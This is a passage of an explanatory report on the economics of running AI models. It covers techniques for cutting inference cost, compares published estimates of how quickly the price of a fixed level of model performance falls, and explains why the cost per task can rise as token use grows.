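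Some of this catching up came from hardware. Epoch AI set the limit at 28 billion parameters for the previous card, the RTX 4090, and 40 billion for the RTX 5090, so EXAONE, with 32 billion, would have been too big for the older card. These limits assume a context of only about 8,000 tokens. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens before reaching an answer, and the cache would then take 15 GB instead of about 6.6 GB. If Epoch AI's other assumptions stay the same, the RTX 5090 would then have room for only about 25 billion parameters.

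Epoch AI's 2026 updates cover open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI reports that the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. That lag is shorter, but many of these models are far too large for a home computer. Kimi K2, for instance, has a trillion parameters, which even when compressed would fill the memory of about 17 RTX 5090s.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) suggests that algorithmic progress doesn't reduce the number of parameters needed for some abilities. Li wrote 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts, such as the founding year of a little-known museum or the research field of a rarely cited computer scientist. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to store them, and earlier research suggests that each parameter holds only about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge.

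Across 100 open-weight models, Li found that larger models answered more factual questions correctly, but newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas the densing law predicts 1.29 points. Li may have overstated the importance of size by dropping any question that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong. Still, the result fits the theory, and it means that a small model can replace a large one more easily when the task needs reasoning, or when the model can look facts up, than when it has to recall them.

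### Paying more for training to save on use

Developers can go further than the earlier example of a half-size Chinchilla, by training even smaller models on even more text. By Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, these models would all match Chinchilla's loss with the same methods:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute relative to Chinchilla | Compute per token of use relative to Chinchilla |
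|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 1.3 | 0.50 |
| 20 billion | 16 trillion | 3.3 | 0.29 |
| 15 billion | 76 trillion | 12 | 0.21 |

The version with 20 billion parameters needs less total compute for training and use than Chinchilla once it has processed about 14 trillion tokens for users, but it has to process about 39 trillion before it needs less than the version with 35 billion. Below about 11 billion parameters, the penalty for small size alone is larger than Chinchilla's two penalties together, so no amount of training text would let the model match Chinchilla.

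Developers now train models on far more tokens per parameter. Epoch AI lists 20 training tokens per parameter for Chinchilla, 214 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, 438 for EXAONE 4.0 32B and 554 for Qwen2.5-32B. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio for open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. That trend counts only active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token, so it also reflects the spread of mixture-of-experts designs. Kimi K2, for example, was trained on 484 tokens per active parameter but only 15.5 per total parameter.

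Distillation, or training on a larger model's output, is another way to improve a small model. That output can be written answers or the larger model's probabilities for every possible next token. The probabilities contain more information than ordinary text, which gives only the token that came next.

The gains can be large. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 per cent on GPQA-Diamond in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released a version trained on the output of its much larger reasoning model, R1, and this version scored 62 per cent. Both versions have the same number of parameters, so a token costs about the same to produce. But the new version reasons at length before it answers, so each answer costs more. The scores also don't show how much of the improvement came from distillation and how much from the longer reasoning.

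Xiao and colleagues found that compressing a large model usually lowers its density. They studied small models made by distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and by pruning, which removes the less important parts of a network. Only Gemma-2-9B was denser than the model it came from. The researchers suspect that the others had too little training after compression. But a less dense model can still be much cheaper to run. The comparison also doesn't show whether a teacher helps, because that would require comparing the small model with one of the same size trained without a teacher.

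### Running a given model for less

**Batching** saves the most in the simple calculation above, and it also works in practice. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* quotes speed tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro in which a single user received 216 tokens a second, while 64 simultaneous users received 40 each. The total rose 12-fold, to 2,560 tokens a second, though each user waited longer. The two tests ran on different chips, so the comparison is rough.

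**Lower precision** means storing each parameter in fewer bits. At 4 bits instead of 16, the chip has only a quarter as much parameter data to read. Some chips also do arithmetic faster on shorter numbers. In Erdil's model, the cost of running the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 falls from $0.70 per million tokens at 16 bits to $0.37 at 8 bits and $0.23 at 4 bits, and the answers arrive faster. These figures are predictions, and they leave out any loss of quality from rounding the parameters. Epoch AI's estimates for gaming cards already assume 4-bit parameters. At 16 bits, an RTX 5090 would have room for only about 11 billion parameters.

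**A smaller cache** makes long documents cheaper to process. A Transformer looks back at earlier text through many parallel "attention heads", and in the original design each head stores its own record of every token in the cache. In Mistral Large 2, groups of 12 heads share one record, which makes the cache a twelfth of the size. DeepSeek-V3 instead stores a compressed summary of each token, which takes up about 60 kilobytes, compared with 360 in Mistral Large 2. With the compression, looking back takes about four times as much arithmetic, but Erdil still expects DeepSeek-V3 to be roughly six times cheaper than Mistral Large 2 on very long documents when speed doesn't matter.

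Providers can also reuse a stored cache. An AI agent working on a program returns to the same files at every step, and without a stored cache the model would have to reprocess them each time. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that in AgentX, a benchmark of long coding tasks, the system found the context it needed already in storage more than 95 per cent of the time.

**Mixture-of-experts** designs reduce the arithmetic by passing each token through only a few of the blocks of parameters, or "experts", in each layer. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, describes this as an 18-fold reduction in computation. That comparison with an ordinary, or dense, model of the same total size overstates the benefit, because the dense model would probably perform better. Mixture-of-experts models generally perform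 somewhere between a dense model with the same number of active parameters and one with the same total. Total parameters seem to matter more for factual knowledge. Li found that they explained 67 per cent of the variation among mixture-of-experts models, compared with 41 per cent for active parameters.

A mixture-of-experts model saves less on memory than on arithmetic, because different tokens use different experts and a batch soon needs nearly all of them. If each token uses one expert in 16, chosen at random, a batch of 16 tokens uses 64 per cent of the experts on average and a batch of 64 uses 98 per cent. The chips then have to read almost the whole model, and they need enough memory to hold all of it whatever the batch size. DeepSeek-V3 has about an eleventh as many active parameters as the dense Llama 3.1 405B, but in Erdil's model a sensible set-up for it costs $1.10 per million tokens,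 compared with $1.31 for Llama. Much of the benefit is in speed instead, as DeepSeek-V3 writes almost twice as fast.

A related method skips individual units within a layer instead of whole experts. *Sparsing Law* (Luo, 2025) reports a 2.4-billion-parameter model in which about 94 per cent of these units stay inactive. It ran 4.1 times as fast as a dense version, a figure that was measured, unlike Erdil's.

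**Speculative decoding** uses a small model to speed up a large one. The small model drafts several tokens, and the large one checks them all in a single pass, so the chip reads the large model's parameters once for the whole draft. If the large model gives a drafted token a probability P and the small model gave it Q, the system accepts the token with probability P/Q, or always if P is larger. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement, using a rule that corrects for the difference between the two models' probabilities. Any given text is then exactly as likely as if the large model had written it alone.

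The speedup depends on how often the large model accepts the small model's guesses. Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70 to 90 per cent for pairs of Llama models. At 80 per cent, a draft of five tokens yields (1 − 0.8⁵)/(1 − 0.8), or about 3.4 tokens per pass of the large model. Drafting takes time too, so the overall gain is smaller. Erdil's model predicts that Llama 3 70B would generate text 66 per cent faster, and Llama 3.1 405B twice as fast, at the same cost per token.

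Speculative decoding mainly makes answers faster, not cheaper. It uses the same spare capacity as batching, since both give the chip more arithmetic to do each time it reads the parameters. A provider that already runs very large batches has little of that capacity left, and every rejected token wastes some of it. The gains from the two methods therefore can't simply be multiplied.

### Who can use the savings

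Anyone who runs an open-weight model can lower its precision or add speculative decoding without training a large model first. They can also use batching, but it saves money only when the model handles several requests at once. Someone running a model at home for personal use has a batch of one and saves nothing this way. A commercial service with thousands of customers can fill its batches, which gives it a large cost advantage over the home user even with the same model and equally good chips.

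Developers normally have to build mixture-of-experts designs and compressed caches into a model from the start, so users depend on them to train a model that has these features. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) names both among the three techniques that let DeepSeek-V3 outperform Llama 3 with a tenth of the training compute. The third was multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict more than one token ahead. DeepSeek published the methods and the model's parameters, so other developers could copy the design and other companies could sell access to the model. Home users benefit less because all 671 billion parameters have to fit in memory.

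Training a small model on more text can take a lot of compute. The 20-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla in the table would need about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Most universities and small companies couldn't do that, but they could use the trained model if its developer released it.

Distillation, by contrast, works only after someone has paid to train a stronger model as the teacher. Epoch AI lists distillation among the reasons that models running on gaming cards have stayed within a year of the frontier, along with better cards and the rapid growth of open-weight models. If the largest developers stopped training bigger models, small ones could keep learning from the existing teachers for a while, but the gains would shrink.

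## How fast is the price of a given level of performance falling, and why?

Published estimates of how the price of AI changes each year range from a slight rise to a 900-fold fall, mainly because researchers have measured different things. Someone who keeps using the same model pays nearly the same price from year to year, while someone who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough pays several times less each year.

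### Three ways to measure the price

One approach is to choose a test score and find the least anyone could pay to reach it. *Metrics of model ability* (2026) calls this "expenditure at fixed score". The measure is undefined for a model that cannot reach the score at any cost.

Statistical agencies more often track the price of the same product over time, using what economists call a matched-model index. For AI, this means tracking what a developer charges for a model that has not changed since its release.

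A quality-adjusted index, also known as a hedonic index, uses all the models on sale. It fits an equation to their prices:

log(price) = constant + β × capability + month effect

β measures how much more the market charges for a more capable model. The month effect shows how far prices have moved for models of equal capability.

Here is an invented market in which two models are on sale in January and two more arrive by July:

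| Model | Test score | Price in January | Price in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | $2 | $2 |
| B | 60 | $10 | $10 |
| C | 60 | not yet released | $2 |
| D | 80 | not yet released | $10 |

A matched-model index shows no change, because A and B cost the same as before. The lowest price for a score of 60 has fallen 80 per cent, from $10 to $2. Fitting the hedonic equation to these six prices gives a smaller fall, 38 per cent, because A and B are still on sale at their old prices and carry the same weight as the cheaper new models.

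### Thirteenfold a year

The most recent large study of the cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score is Epoch AI's report by Emberson and Roodman. It covers three years and five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises the report.

The cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47 per cent a quarter. This leaves about 8 per cent of the original cost after a year (0.53⁴), a 13-fold fall. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games. Rougher evidence suggests that costs had been falling at the overall rate since November 2021, when OpenAI made GPT-3 generally available.

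The cost of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. It drops by 66 per cent a quarter at first (75-fold a year), but by only 32 per cent a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for an ability nobody else sells, until rivals and better technology bring the price down.

In Roodman and Bye's main example, the price fell much faster than the average. On 31 January 2025, OpenAI released a model in its o3 series that could score 75 per cent on the science test GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents. Roodman and Bye calculate a 725-fold fall from the unrounded figures. That is about 80-fold a year (725^(12/18)).

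Part of the explanation is that the example starts when the score was new and expensive. If the quarterly rate slows gradually from 66 to 32 per cent over two years, a new score should become roughly 100 to 140 times cheaper in its first 18 months, which leaves a factor of five to seven unexplained.

A price cut probably accounts for most of the rest. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 per cent, or fivefold (OpenAI, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). The example seems to use the lower price, because at the launch price of $6 per million output tokens, 0.04 cents would buy at most 67 tokens, which is very little for a hard science question. At the new price of $1.20, it buys at most 333, a short answer.

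### Earlier and higher estimates

In 2025, Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given test score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year. They tracked the price per token, so their figures don't account for how many tokens a model needs to answer a question.

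The 900-fold figure is an extrapolation. The fastest decline in Cottier and colleagues' data is in the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond. The cheapest model that could do so cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 and $0.12 that December, a 63-fold fall in seven months. Their trend line passes through only four models, and extending it to a full year gives a fall of about 870-fold. They warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

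*Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* reports another high rate, equivalent to a fall of about 64-fold each year. The cost of matching GPT-4's 2023 score on WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, fell from about 60 cents to 0.14 cents.

Epoch AI has since become more cautious about its 2025 figures. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that they leave out the long outputs of reasoning models and are probably unusually vulnerable to distortion by models that developers have tuned to the tests. It suggests that prices fall very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year instead. For example, the price of scoring about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, fell threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

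### Pricing whole tests

Gundlach and colleagues also arrived at 5- to 10-fold in *The Price of Progress*, using many more models than Cottier and colleagues. They took archived prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. To calculate the cost of running a whole benchmark, they multiplied the cheapest provider's prices for each model by the number of tokens the model had used in Epoch AI's tests.

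Their data cover GPQA Diamond, a set of competition mathematics problems called OTIS Mock AIME, and SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs. The GPQA Diamond data contain 138 prices for 93 models, but SWE-bench Verified has only 21 prices for 19 models. For each benchmark they fitted the equation

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where t is time in years. The logit of a score is the logarithm of its odds. β₂ gives the yearly change in price at a fixed score, so if β₂ is −1.67, the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

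For their main estimates, Gundlach and colleagues dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, because a buyer looking for value would ignore it. The yearly price falls for the rest, with 90 per cent intervals, were:

| Benchmark | All remaining models | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, after allowing for cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.2 (1.5 to 6.8) |
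| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) | 3.3 (1.4 to 7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | too few models | too few models |

The interval for SWE-bench Verified is so wide that prices on that benchmark may not have fallen at all. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year among the highest-scoring models but only 1.7-fold a year among the lowest-scoring.

### From prices to algorithms

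In the last two columns of the table, Gundlach and colleagues try to separate the causes. Any company can run an open-weight model and sell access to it, so competition should keep the price of access close to the cost of the chips. A fall in that price therefore probably reflects lower costs. Gundlach and colleagues then removed the effect of cheaper chips, which they put at 30 per cent a year, and attributed the remaining threefold fall to algorithms.

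Using the same table, we can divide the total price fall into three factors. The gap between the first two columns gives a rough measure of competition:

| Cause | GPQA Diamond | Share of total (log scale) | OTIS Mock AIME | Share of total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 70% | 3.3 | 48% |
| Cheaper chips | 1.4 | 21% | 1.4 | 15% |
| Competition | 1.2 | 9% | 2.5 | 37% |
| Total | 5.3 | 100% | 11.7 | 100% |

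Algorithms are the largest factor on both tests, but the "algorithms" row is whatever remains after removing the other two factors. It includes better training data, distillation, and anything that lets a provider get more use out of each chip. It would also include any reduction in margins by providers of open-weight models during this period.

The adjustment for chips may be slightly too large. Gundlach and colleagues took it from an Epoch AI analysis titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", but a 30 per cent improvement in performance per dollar lowers the cost of the same work by 23 per cent, not 30. With that correction, algorithms would account for a factor of about 3.5 or 3.6.

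The choice of models matters far more. With every open-weight model included, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, a smaller drop than cheaper chips alone should have produced. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were aiming for something other than a low price on these tests, such as speed. The threefold rate therefore describes the best-value models, which matter most to buyers who compare their options. Many other models improved much less.

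### Progress at constant cost

Part of the improvement in models also came from spending more on each answer. To measure this, Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much scores rose each year, then repeated the calculation with the cost of running the test held constant.

On GPQA Diamond, the logit score rose about half as fast when cost was held constant, by 0.68 a year instead of 1.30. The odds of a right answer therefore grew about twofold a year at constant cost, compared with 3.7-fold when costs could rise.

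Accounting for cost made less difference on the other two tests, lowering the yearly rise from 2.6 to 2.2 in mathematics and from 1.1 to 0.89 on SWE-bench Verified. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improved those skills without directly making models more expensive to run.

Meanwhile, running the best model available became more expensive. The cost of a record score rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the test, though these rates are rough because only five to seven models set records on each test. This rise is compatible with falling prices for a given level of performance, because each new record took much more computation than the last. If a unit of inference becomes 10 times cheaper but the next record needs 100 times as many units, the record costs 10 times as much.

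### Indexes of the whole market

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026), an economist at the University of Oxford, built an index that covers far more than the cheapest models. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers and estimated each model's capability from its scores on up to 64 benchmarks. The main results cover January 2025 to July 2026.

Zhu's preferred index fell by about 40 per cent a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 59 per cent. The prices of unchanged models fell by only 7 per cent a year.

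The whole quality-adjusted decline came from better models, because the average posted price rose slightly. In log units, the average price rose by 0.07 a year, while improvements in capability were worth 0.58 a year at the market premium for better models. The quality-adjusted price therefore fell by 0.51 a year, or 40 per cent.

The decline was also uneven. Half of it happened in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the index. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, though the estimate for those months is uncertain enough that a modest decline is possible.

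In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tracked the prices and usage of models on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can buy access to models from many companies and switch between them by changing one line of code. Their index gives more weight to heavily used models and adjusts for capability, speed and the length of text a model can handle.

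This index fell by 71 per cent a year, or 3.4-fold. The prices of unchanged models fell by 14 per cent a year if every model counts equally, but rose by about 11 per cent if models are weighted by use. The rise came from two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose developers launched them at promotional prices and later charged more.

The average price OpenRouter's customers paid per token fell by only 17 per cent a year. They could have bought the same capability for 71 per cent less, but they mostly chose better models.

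### Why the figures differ

On a common scale, the estimates are:

| Source | What it measures | Period | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Cheapest token from a model that reaches a given score | 2021 to 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a given score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given score among the best-value models | 2024 to 2025 | 5- to 12-fold |
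| Zhang and colleagues | Quality-adjusted index, weighted by use | 2024 to 2026 | 3.4-fold |
| Zhu | Quality-adjusted index, unweighted | 2025 to 2026 | 1.7-fold |
| Zhang and colleagues | Unchanged models, unweighted | 2024 to 2026 | 1.2-fold |
| Zhu | Unchanged models | 2025 to 2026 | 1.1-fold |

The largest falls are for the cheapest models, partly because an index of the whole market also includes old or overpriced models. But Zhu also found that the price per token of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability fell only 1.6-fold a year for a middling level and 2.3-fold for a higher one. Cheap models had already reached these levels by January 2025, and studies by Epoch AI and by Gundlach and colleagues both found that the price of long-established abilities falls more slowly.

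Zhu's index also misses savings from models that need fewer tokens. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach the score, while OpenAI's later GPT-5.2 needed 5 million. The total cost fell threefold while the number of tokens fell almost ninefold, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much. A per-token measure would show a price rise even though the buyer paid less. In other cases it overstates the savings, because many reasoning models have a low price per token but use far more tokens.

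Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. The token counts all came from the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to assume that each model used the same number of tokens in earlier months. The data also included only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's study, too few to confirm or contradict the 13-fold rate.

Giving popular models more weight makes the fall in price steeper. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, Zhu found that the price fell 7-fold when every model counted equally and 21-fold when models were weighted by use. The sample is small and unusual, but the result suggests that weighting explains part of the gap between Zhu's main result and that of Zhang and colleagues.

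The estimates also cover different periods, which explains some of the rest. Cottier and colleagues' data include the first years of commercial language models, when prices started very high. An index from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, fell by about 80 per cent between March 2023 and January 2025, which Zhu converts to 59 per cent a year. Zhu's own data include the first half of 2026, when prices were flat, and end in the month when OpenAI cut Luna's price.

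The 5- to 13-fold estimates are the most relevant for a buyer who can switch models freely, at least for abilities that are still fairly new. The 71 per cent index better describes the market as a whole. A firm that has built its software around one model and doesn't want to test another should expect to save almost nothing.

### Lower costs or thinner margins?

A falling price doesn't prove the seller's costs have fallen, and the Luna price cut is a useful test case. Luna launched at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, according to the announcement quoted in Willison (2026), and the prices were later cut to $0.20 and $1.20. OpenAI said it was passing on efficiency gains and gave figures for two of them. Better low-level code had helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20 per cent, and other experiments had made token generation over 15 per cent more efficient.

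If both gains applied fully to Luna and didn't overlap, costs would have fallen to about 70 per cent of their earlier level (0.8/1.15). A 30 per cent saving cannot by itself explain an 80 per cent price cut. OpenAI also credits years of earlier improvements, which may have made Luna much cheaper to run than its launch price implied. If so, the launch price included a large margin, and OpenAI gave some of it up.

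The prices of the other models in the family also suggest that OpenAI wasn't simply passing on its savings. It cut the price of the mid-sized Terra by 20 per cent but not that of Sol, the most capable. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put OpenAI under pressure. Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026) says that, on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro without its price cut. OpenAI had less reason to cut Sol's price, since fewer models could replace it.

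American companies also compete with each other on price. The Information's *Anthropic's Margin is OpenAI's Opportunity* reports that OpenAI's efforts to undercut Anthropic were producing some results. At Rippling, a software firm, Anthropic's models did 57 per cent of the engineers' AI coding work in May and OpenAI's did 16 per cent, but OpenAI's later overtook them.

Epoch AI attributes the price falls between 2023 and 2025 to both competition and greater efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues noticed a sudden price drop among closed models with middling GPQA Diamond scores but no matching drop among open-weight ones, which suggests that companies had cut their margins.

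However, thinner margins can lower prices only down to cost. A company that charges four times its costs can cut its price by a factor of four before it starts losing money. After that, its price can keep falling only if its costs fall or investors cover the losses.

### Are investors paying the difference?

Nils Lehr, commenting under Roodman and Bye's article, argued that AI prices are low partly because investors cover the companies' losses. Lehr expects the price curve would be much flatter with those losses added back.

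Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, reports that Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $17 billion. But a company can lose money overall while profiting on every answer it sells, because it also pays for research and for training its next models. The relevant comparison is between what customers pay and what it costs to serve them.

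Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter. If that is right, customers paid more than the company spent on all its compute, including any used for training. The estimate is hard to reconcile with Rubio-Licht's account, in which computing costs were the main cause of the loss. A loss of $23.3 billion on revenue of $17 billion means total costs of about $40 billion, and Epoch AI's figure would be only a quarter of that. The two sources may count computing costs differently, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

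Margins at OpenAI have shrunk, but not by enough to explain the price falls. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites press reports that its adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, fell from 40 per cent in 2024 to about 33 per cent in 2025. A company charges 1.67 times its direct costs (1/0.60) at a 40 per cent margin and 1.49 times at 33 per cent. If costs stayed the same, that change would lower prices by about 10 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for a fivefold fall.

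Another objection to the idea that subsidies drive the trend is that a subsidy would have to keep growing to make prices keep falling. If costs had not fallen, a seller that broke even at the start would be charging about 1/2,200 of its costs after three years of 13-fold annual price falls. Companies whose usage had grown enormously would then have lost far more than they did.

Prices for open-weight models are further evidence against the subsidy explanation. Companies that host these models compete to sell the same product and have less to gain from selling at a loss to win market share, yet their best-value prices fell more than fourfold a year. Investors may be covering some hosts' losses too, so this doesn't rule out subsidies entirely.

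Subsidies are much more plausible for subscriptions. The research firm SemiAnalysis bought several plans from OpenAI and Anthropic and used them for heavy coding work until it reached the weekly limits. The headline of TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026) refers to the most extreme result. But the $14,000 is what the same usage would cost at OpenAI's published per-token prices, and serving it may cost OpenAI much less.

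*OpenAI和Anthropic的订阅模式正在暴露出尖锐的成本压力* (科技刀哥, 2026) reports break-even points from the same test, which indicate how far the cost of serving is below the listed price. OpenAI starts losing money on its $200 plan when a customer uses about 5.7 per cent of the allowance. That much use would cost about $800 at per-token prices, so SemiAnalysis must be estimating that it costs about $200 to serve, a quarter of the listed price. Anthropic's $200 plan breaks even at 10 per cent of an allowance worth about $8,000, which gives the same ratio.

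On these figures, a subscriber who used the whole OpenAI allowance would cost the company about $3,500 a month, so light users and investors subsidise heavy users. But customers who pay by the token would be paying about four times what it costs to serve them. The price studies use per-token prices, so subsidised subscriptions don't directly affect their results. The fourfold ratio is SemiAnalysis's estimate, and per-token margins probably vary a lot between models.

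Companies may also choose low margins. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company expects so much usage that it won't need very high margins to pay for training, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026). If usage grows less than expected, some prices may have to rise, as they did for the two promotional models on OpenRouter.

### Models tuned to the tests

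Most of these studies measure quality by benchmark scores. If a new, cheap model scores well because its training data included the test questions, or because its developer optimised it for that kind of question, part of the measured price fall isn't real. Epoch AI warns that distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem to be more brittle in other work.

Ten benchmarks link the capabilities of older and newer models in the index. Zhu checked the nine with enough data to see whether models released in different years scored unexpectedly well or badly, and on six of them they did. Leaked test questions could produce this pattern, but so could other differences between older and newer models.

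Removing those six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it did change the gaps between their scores, and so how much extra capability seemed to add to the price. Under the preferred method, the yearly price fall shrank from 40 to 29 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. Under Zhu's two other methods, it shrank from 53 to 30 per cent and from 59 to 32 per cent. Tests that favour newer models could therefore account for a large part of the measured decline, though in each case the best estimate is still that prices fell several times faster than they did for unchanged models.

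Customer spending is a useful check on whether benchmark gains reflect real improvements, because customers have no reason to care about a score that doesn't help them. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model on OpenRouter typically loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, mostly to newer models from rival companies. Customers also strongly favour models with higher measured capability at a given price, which would be surprising if models had improved only on tests.

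But the pattern varies greatly by task. Leading models lose their share of use fastest in programming, where it halves in about nine weeks. It takes about seven months to halve in role-play, and Zhang and colleagues found no decline in translation over the first year. Price falls measured on benchmarks may therefore be a reasonable guide to what programmers gain from new models, but a poor one for people who mainly need translations.

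## Why can the cost of a task rise while prices fall?

Most studies of falling prices track either the price of a token or the cost of reaching a fixed test score. A firm's bill depends on three numbers:

spending = price per token × tokens per task × number of tasks

The first two multiplied together give the cost per task. If tokens per task grow faster than the token price falls, each task becomes more expensive, as in this invented case:

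| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 | one tenth |
| Tokens per task | 5,000 | 100,000 | 20 times |
| Cost per task | $0.05 | $0.10 | 2 times |
| Tasks per month | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |
| Monthly spending | $50 | $100 | 2 times |

If the firm also gives the model three times as many tasks, it will spend $300 a month. Price elasticity measures how much the number of tasks responds to a price cut, but the cost of each task can double whatever the elasticity is.

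### Why a task takes more tokens

Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens too. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much extra pretraining compute would raise test scores as much as reasoning does. They fitted a curve linking pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's GPT models. According to the curve, matching the GPQA Diamond score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, would take about 9 times the pretraining compute of GPT-4o, which o1 was probably built on. Estimates for other tests and for Anthropic's Claude models were similar, with a central value of around 10 and a range from 1 to 100. The reasoning models probably needed less than 20 per cent more training compute.

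That gain leaves out the compute used to answer questions. Ho and Berg found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that turning on its "extended thinking" mode multiplied its output by another 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as many tokens. Reasoning improved the model with very little training compute, but answering questions then took much more. If Anthropic had instead used ten times the pretraining compute and kept Chinchilla's balance between parameters and data, the model would have had about 3.2 times as many parameters (the square root of 10), and an answer of the same length would have taken only about 3.2 times the compute.

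These figures are rough because Ho and Berg had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and their curve doesn't account for other improvements in pretraining. About a tenth of the benchmarks they checked showed essentially no benefit from reasoning, and on such tasks a customer would be paying for extra tokens that barely improve the results, if at all.

Customers can usually choose a model's effort setting. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, that OpenAI model costs from $1.42 per task at the lowest setting to $6.24 at the highest, although the price per token is the same at every setting.

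A task can cost more after a price cut if the model uses more tokens. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, asked several models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. OpenAI had made GPT-6.2 Astra's tokens 20 per cent cheaper than GPT-6 Astra's, but at maximum effort the cost of the drawing rose from 63 cents to 89, so the newer model must have used about 75 per cent more tokens. One setting lower, the cost fell from 34 cents to 18, which implies about a third fewer tokens. One drawing at each setting is too few to show what usually happens. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Opus 4.6 used about 58 million output tokens on a full suite of tests, twice as many as Opus 4.5.

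Agents also use more tokens because they reread their instructions, files and earlier results at every step. In Artificial Analysis' tests, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort read 1.68 billion tokens and wrote 54.3 million, a ratio of 31 to 1. At its launch prices, the writing cost about $2,700. The reading would have cost $16,800 at the full input price, or $1,680 if every token had come from the provider's cache at the discounted rate. An agent's bill therefore depends heavily on how much of its reading comes from the cache.

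Token use can affect the cost of a task as much as token prices do. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on coding tasks at about 60 per cent of the cost. The two models had the same listed token prices, but Astra used fewer tokens than any other agent tested.

Failed attempts cost money as well. If an agent succeeds with probability p and someone can tell when it has failed, it needs 1/p attempts on average. *Agent economics*, a rough model posted on a web forum, assumes that the chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. If that amount is one hour, a one-hour task takes two attempts on average, a four-hour task 16 and an eight-hour task 256. That is close to a worst case, because a sensible user would check the work at intermediate stages and redo only the part that went wrong.

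### Will the extra cost last?

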